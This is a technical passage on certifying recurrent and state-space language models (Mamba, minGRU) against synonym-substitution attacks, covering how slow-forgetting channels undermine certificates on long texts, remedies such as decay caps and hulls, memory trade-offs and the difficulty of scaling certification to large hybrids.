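Boxes are usually too loose to prove anything about a model trained in the ordinary way. Xie and Alanwar trained small Mamba and minGRU-type models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The models labeled about 88% of the reviews correctly, but boxes certified none of the reviews when an attacker could replace every word with any of up to eight near-synonyms.

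Certified training adapts the model to the verifier. For each training review, a program computes a box that covers all allowed substitutions, finds the worst score in the box, and adjusts the model's weights to improve that score. The looseness of the bounds fell from at least 508 with ordinary training to between 1.65 and 2.01 with certified training, and boxes could then certify about 76% of the reviews. However, clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified reviews) dropped to 84% for the minGRU-type models and 82% for Mamba, and a training run took over an hour instead of two or three minutes.

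These certificates cover a review on its own. Many of them fail when a long stretch of other text comes before the review.

### The blind spot of short training texts

In Mamba and minGRU, a channel that forgets slowly also takes in little from each token. Suppose uncertain inputs would eventually widen a channel's box to a half-width of Q. With a constant decay a, the half-width after n tokens is

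Q(1 − aⁿ).

The channel's time constant, 1/(1 − a), is roughly the number of tokens in which it loses 63% of its old content. With a time constant of 100 tokens, the box reaches 99% of Q within 512 tokens, the maximum length of the training reviews. With a time constant of a million tokens, it reaches only 0.05% of Q. The slower channel's box is therefore about 1,900 times narrower at that length, although it still grows to Q in a long enough text.

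Xie and Alanwar prove a general version of this. As a Mamba or minGRU channel gets slower, the width of its box after any fixed number of tokens goes to zero, but the width in the limit of endless text generally does not. Training can therefore improve a model's measured robustness without making it any more robust on long texts. Slowing a channel doesn't have this effect in a layer whose write stays the same size as the decay approaches 1, because there it makes the box wider.

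The minGRU-type models developed very slow channels, with time constants of up to 620,000 tokens. Boxes certified 75.7% of reviews with no added text, 61.1% after 1,024 tokens of software-license text, and 45.9% after 4,096. The share fell to 30.3% in the limit of endless repetitions of a 1,024-token passage. The boxes explain only part of this loss, since about half of the certificates lost in the limit were for reviews that the model itself mislabeled after the extra text. Xie and Alanwar restored 75% of the rest by resetting the boxes of channels slower than 512 tokens to their width after one repetition. This reset is a diagnostic and doesn't give a valid certificate.

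The theorem shows that training can take advantage of slow channels, but it doesn't always. In three runs, Mamba lost between 7% and 45% of its certificates in the limit. Xie and Alanwar also trained a layer with fixed decays whose write does shrink as the decay approaches 1. They predicted that it would develop slow channels too, but its slowest channel had a time constant of only 275 tokens, and the layer kept 96% of its certificates.

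### Remedies

One remedy is to make the training objective cover text of unlimited length, using either a hull or a fixed point. The hull is a box that covers the state after any number of repetitions of a passage, and the fixed point is the box that the state approaches as the passage repeats forever. Slowing a channel down doesn't shrink either box to zero. Another remedy is to cap the time constants. For example, multiplying every decay by 1 − 1/512 keeps every time constant below 512 tokens.

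The table gives averages over three training runs. "Certified" means the model labels the review correctly after any number of repetitions of a given 1,024-token passage, whatever synonyms the attacker chooses in the review and in each repetition.

| Certified training with | minGRU-type: clean accuracy | minGRU-type: certified | Mamba: clean accuracy | Mamba: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 84.0% | 11.1% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
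| Cap of 128 tokens | 84.5% | 67.3% | 81.2% | 72.1% |
| Cap of 512 tokens | 83.7% | 62.5% | 82.8% | 63.3% |
| Fixed point | 82.9% | 69.6% | 79.9% | 70.6% |
| Hull | 82.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% | 66.2% |
| Hull and cap of 512 tokens | 83.7% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 65.0% |

For the minGRU-type model, the hull and the cap together raised the certified share from 11.1% to 72.2% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The guarantee covers any number of repetitions of the passage, but this adds little to a guarantee for a single repetition, for which the certified share was 73.8%. With a cap of 512 tokens, at most 14% of a channel's content remains after one repetition, so further repetitions change little.

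Mamba with the hull and the cap kept 99% of the certificates it had for reviews on their own, but its clean accuracy was 9.9 points lower than without a remedy. Its three runs reached 72.5%, 79.0% and 65.2%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 28.6 points to a gain of 8.8, so the true effect is very uncertain. The 99% is also a share of fewer certificates. The fixed point and the 128-token cap each certified more reviews in total and lowered accuracy by only about 2 points and 1 point, respectively.

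A guarantee about generated text would have to cover far more than repetitions of one passage. Xie and Alanwar tried to certify every text made from a given set of tokens. Their certificate proved nothing for sets of 8 or 64 tokens but worked for a single common token, where it covered 76% of reviews with the minGRU-type model and 86% with Mamba, both trained with the hull and the cap.

### Forgetting makes certification easier

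A model that ignores earlier text is easy to certify against changes in that text. In the least accurate Mamba run with the hull and the cap, the slowest channel had a time constant of only 41.5 tokens. Boxes certified 55.0% of reviews in that run, whether the passage appeared before the review once or was repeated without limit.

To measure forgetting, Xie and Alanwar put extra text after a review and asked for the review's label at the end. After 4,096 words of extra text, the models with caps of 128 or 512 tokens retained no detectable trace of the review. They almost always gave the same answer when the review was replaced with a different one, and their accuracy was no better than chance. A cap of 512 tokens leaves at most 0.03% of a channel's content after 4,096 tokens.

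Most models without a cap had also forgotten the review by then, including those trained in the ordinary way, so this test doesn't show that the remedies reduce memory much. The exception was the minGRU-type model without a remedy, which still retained a trace of the review in two of three runs. It also had the lowest certified share in the table, at 11.1%, so some of the slow channels that make certification hard may also help the model retain information.

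A separate experiment tested the models' memory. Each training text was a review followed by up to 1,024 neutral words and a marker where the model had to give the review's label. The table shows the results after 1,024 neutral words. The certificates again cover any number of repetitions of a passage before the review, and also cover synonym substitutions in the words after it.

| Training | minGRU-type: accuracy | minGRU-type: certified | Mamba: accuracy | Mamba: certified |
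|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | not measured | 86.4% | not measured |
| Certified, no remedy | 83.0% | 8.8% | 80.5% | 2.1% |
| Certified, cap of 128 tokens | 52.3% | 43.7% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| Certified, cap of 2,048 tokens | 81.0% | 66.0% | 78.2% | 68.9% |
| Certified, fixed point | 81.4% | 9.3% | 68.8% | 65.6% |

The minGRU-type model with a cap of 128 tokens retained no information about the review and its answers were no better than chance, yet boxes certified 43.7% of them. A model that gives the same answer to every review is right about half the time, and no substitution can change its answer. The certified share therefore means little without the model's accuracy.

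A cap of 2,048 tokens, twice the longest gap in training, gave the best balance. It preserved most certificates, and accuracy was only about 2 points lower than with certified training and no remedy. The hull without a cap also worked for the minGRU-type model, which reached 78.6% accuracy, with 72.4% certified. But with Mamba, two of the three hull runs stayed below 60% accuracy even when there was no gap.

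Choosing such a cap requires knowing how long the model will need to remember. In ordinarily trained Mamba models, a cap of 2,048 tokens lowered accuracy after 4,096 words from 80.6% to 67.3%. However, a model can still use some information older than the cap. Mamba with a cap of 128 tokens reached 71.1% after 1,024 words, when its channels had kept at most 0.03% of their content, because the rest of the network could use even this small remainder.

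Xie and Alanwar also prove that no single certificate of their kind can cover both positive and negative reviews when the text after them can be any length. Better training can't remove this restriction. If the same passage repeats forever after the review, the state approaches a limit that doesn't depend on the review, so one of the two labels must eventually be wrong.

Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* that a Mamba channel's sensitivity to an early token generally shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. To counteract this, the model must push its decays toward 1 on later tokens, but a cap on the decays prevents this. In one test, a model had to output the fifth token of a 50-token sequence. A Mamba layer that received each token's position always succeeded, because it could write the fifth token to its state and then nearly stop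 updating the state. Models with fixed decays were right less than 10% of the time, with or without positions.

### A penalty, and a simpler classifier

The contraction penalty that Thapliyal uses also limits memory. It adds to the training error whenever the row-sum norm of the state matrix exceeds 1, which pushes the model to shrink its old state at every step. On a dataset of toxic comments, the penalty raised the certified share from 41% to 59%. The row-sum condition is stricter than stability requires, so some of the memory it removes may have been harmless.

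Thapliyal then used the penalty in a two-layer classifier to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to produce harmful content. The classifier detected 99.4% and 98.8% of harmful requests in two collections it had not been trained on. But the certification theorem covers only the simpler linear model, not this classifier.

A logistic regression on the average of the prompt's token embeddings did at least as well as the recurrent classifier on every detection measure. Thapliyal concludes that the recurrent classifier's advantage is formal certification, which no such probe provides. But this probe is easier to certify than any recurrent model. If an attacker can move each embedding coordinate by at most δ, each coordinate of the average also moves by at most δ, so the score changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights. This bound is exact at every prompt length. The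 probe ignores word order, but that evidently didn't matter on these benchmarks.

### State tracking against ease of enclosure

Boxes add no error over time when channels evolve separately with decays between 0 and 1. But such layers are poor at state tracking, or keeping a fact up to date as the input changes it. Parity is a simple case of state tracking. Huang and colleagues cite Merrill et al. (2024) and Grazzi et al. (2025) among the studies that examine which formal languages state-space models can recognize.

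Suppose a channel reads a long run of ones. Each step applies the same update h ← ah + u, with a between 0 and 1, so h moves steadily toward u/(1 − a) even though the parity of the count flips every time. A second layer's inputs therefore settle, and so does its state. Eventually rounding makes the states for odd and even counts indistinguishable.

A decay of −1 solves the problem, because the state can flip between 1 and −1 forever. Boxes remain exact for separate channels with negative decays, but at −1 errors no longer fade. If each write is uncertain by 0.001, the box has a half-width of 1 after 1,000 steps and no longer separates the two cases. With a decay of −0.99, the half-width stays below 0.1, but the stored value shrinks to about 0.00004 over the same 1,000 steps. For given inputs, a linear update shrinks the error in a stored value at the same rate as the difference between two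 stored values.

Classical recurrent networks can avoid this. The update h ← −tanh(3h) maps the interval [0.9, 1.1] into [−0.998, −0.991], and [−1.1, −0.9] into [0.991, 0.998]. Errors shrink within each interval, while the two intervals stay far apart. Together they therefore give a tight invariant for a memory that never fades. Nonlinear recurrences are generally harder to analyze, but they can correct errors in a way that a single linear recurrent layer can't.

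Newer designs track state with richer linear updates, which are harder to enclose. For example, no known shape closely encloses Mamba-3's rotations. The delta rule multiplies the part of the state along the current key by 1 − β. This factor is negative when β exceeds 1, and at β = 2 the update reflects the state.

Developers are adopting these layers in large models. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that Merrill et al. released in 2026, has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers. In their study of long-context hybrids, Liu and colleagues cite Olmo Hybrid and Kimi K3 as evidence that mixing linear and full attention makes large models more expressive and pretraining more efficient.

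A layer that is harder to enclose may still have smaller errors in practice. In *LinearKV*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) split long texts into 512-token chunks, computed a recurrent state for each chunk separately, and combined the results. In a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, which have the simplest boxes, the error in one deep layer was about twice the size of the true state. In two hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers, including Olmo Hybrid, the error was always smaller than the state. This may be because Mamba-2 scales all errors within a head by the same decay, while the delta rule can erase some of them. But the comparison covers only three models, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

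### Copying and recall

Any fixed-size memory can hold only a limited amount of text. Storing an arbitrary text of n tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 requires about 15.6n bits. By this count, the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-4B, with 16 bits per number, could in principle store about 13 million tokens.

Trained models have trouble much earlier. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues cite work by Jelassi et al. (2024) and Arora et al. (2023) in which Mamba struggled with retrieval tasks such as copying from the input. Some weaknesses have causes other than the size of the state. In their own experiments, Mamba had difficulty matching a sequence with its reverse, and they traced this to the short convolution before the recurrent layer. Performance improved considerably when they let information bypass the convolution.

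Recall can also be easier than copying. Huang and colleagues construct one-layer Mamba models that look up the values of several keys seen earlier. The size of these models doesn't depend on the length of the text, because the state has to hold only the key–value pairs.

In hybrids, attention does most of the retrieval, so the recurrent layers may need less memory. Liu and colleagues tested this indirectly on long-context hybrids with up to about a billion parameters. They limited linear attention to a window of recent tokens and strengthened the long-range attention layers. The resulting model retrieved a single fact from texts of 64,000 tokens with 100% accuracy, without training on texts that long.

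This suggests that capping the memory of a hybrid's recurrent layers might reduce accuracy only slightly, although none of these experiments involved certificates. The long-range information would then be in the key-value cache, for which the known invariants are much coarser.

### From certified models to deployed ones

All the models in Xie and Alanwar's certified-training experiments have two layers of width 64, and none started from a pretrained language model. With 16 state values per channel and Mamba's usual doubling of the width to 128 inside each layer, the recurrent state holds 2 × 128 × 16 = 4,096 numbers. Qwen3.5-4B's recurrent state is about 3,000 times as large.

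Boxes are fast enough to compute that size alone might not rule out larger models. The hull took about 0.1 seconds per review for the minGRU-type model and 0.65 seconds for Mamba, on one processor thread. Tighter methods are already slow at this scale. On Mamba, a full analysis with linear bounds finished within 30 minutes for only 5 of 30 short reviews. Large models would therefore probably have to rely on boxes or other shapes that are similarly fast to compute, which would require training that keeps those shapes tight. In the review experiments, certified training for Mamba took about 30 times as long per run as ordinary training, and about 60 times as long with the hull.

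| Model | Numbers in the recurrent state | Longest text covered |
|---|---|---|
| Jacoby and colleagues' speaker networks (2020) | 2 to 8 | 20 steps |
| Lin and Hong's largest ReLU networks (2026) | 128 | 45 steps |
| Xie and Alanwar's Mamba models (2026) | about 4,096 | any number of repetitions of a given passage, then a review |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.6 million, plus 16,384 per token in the cache | no known certificate |
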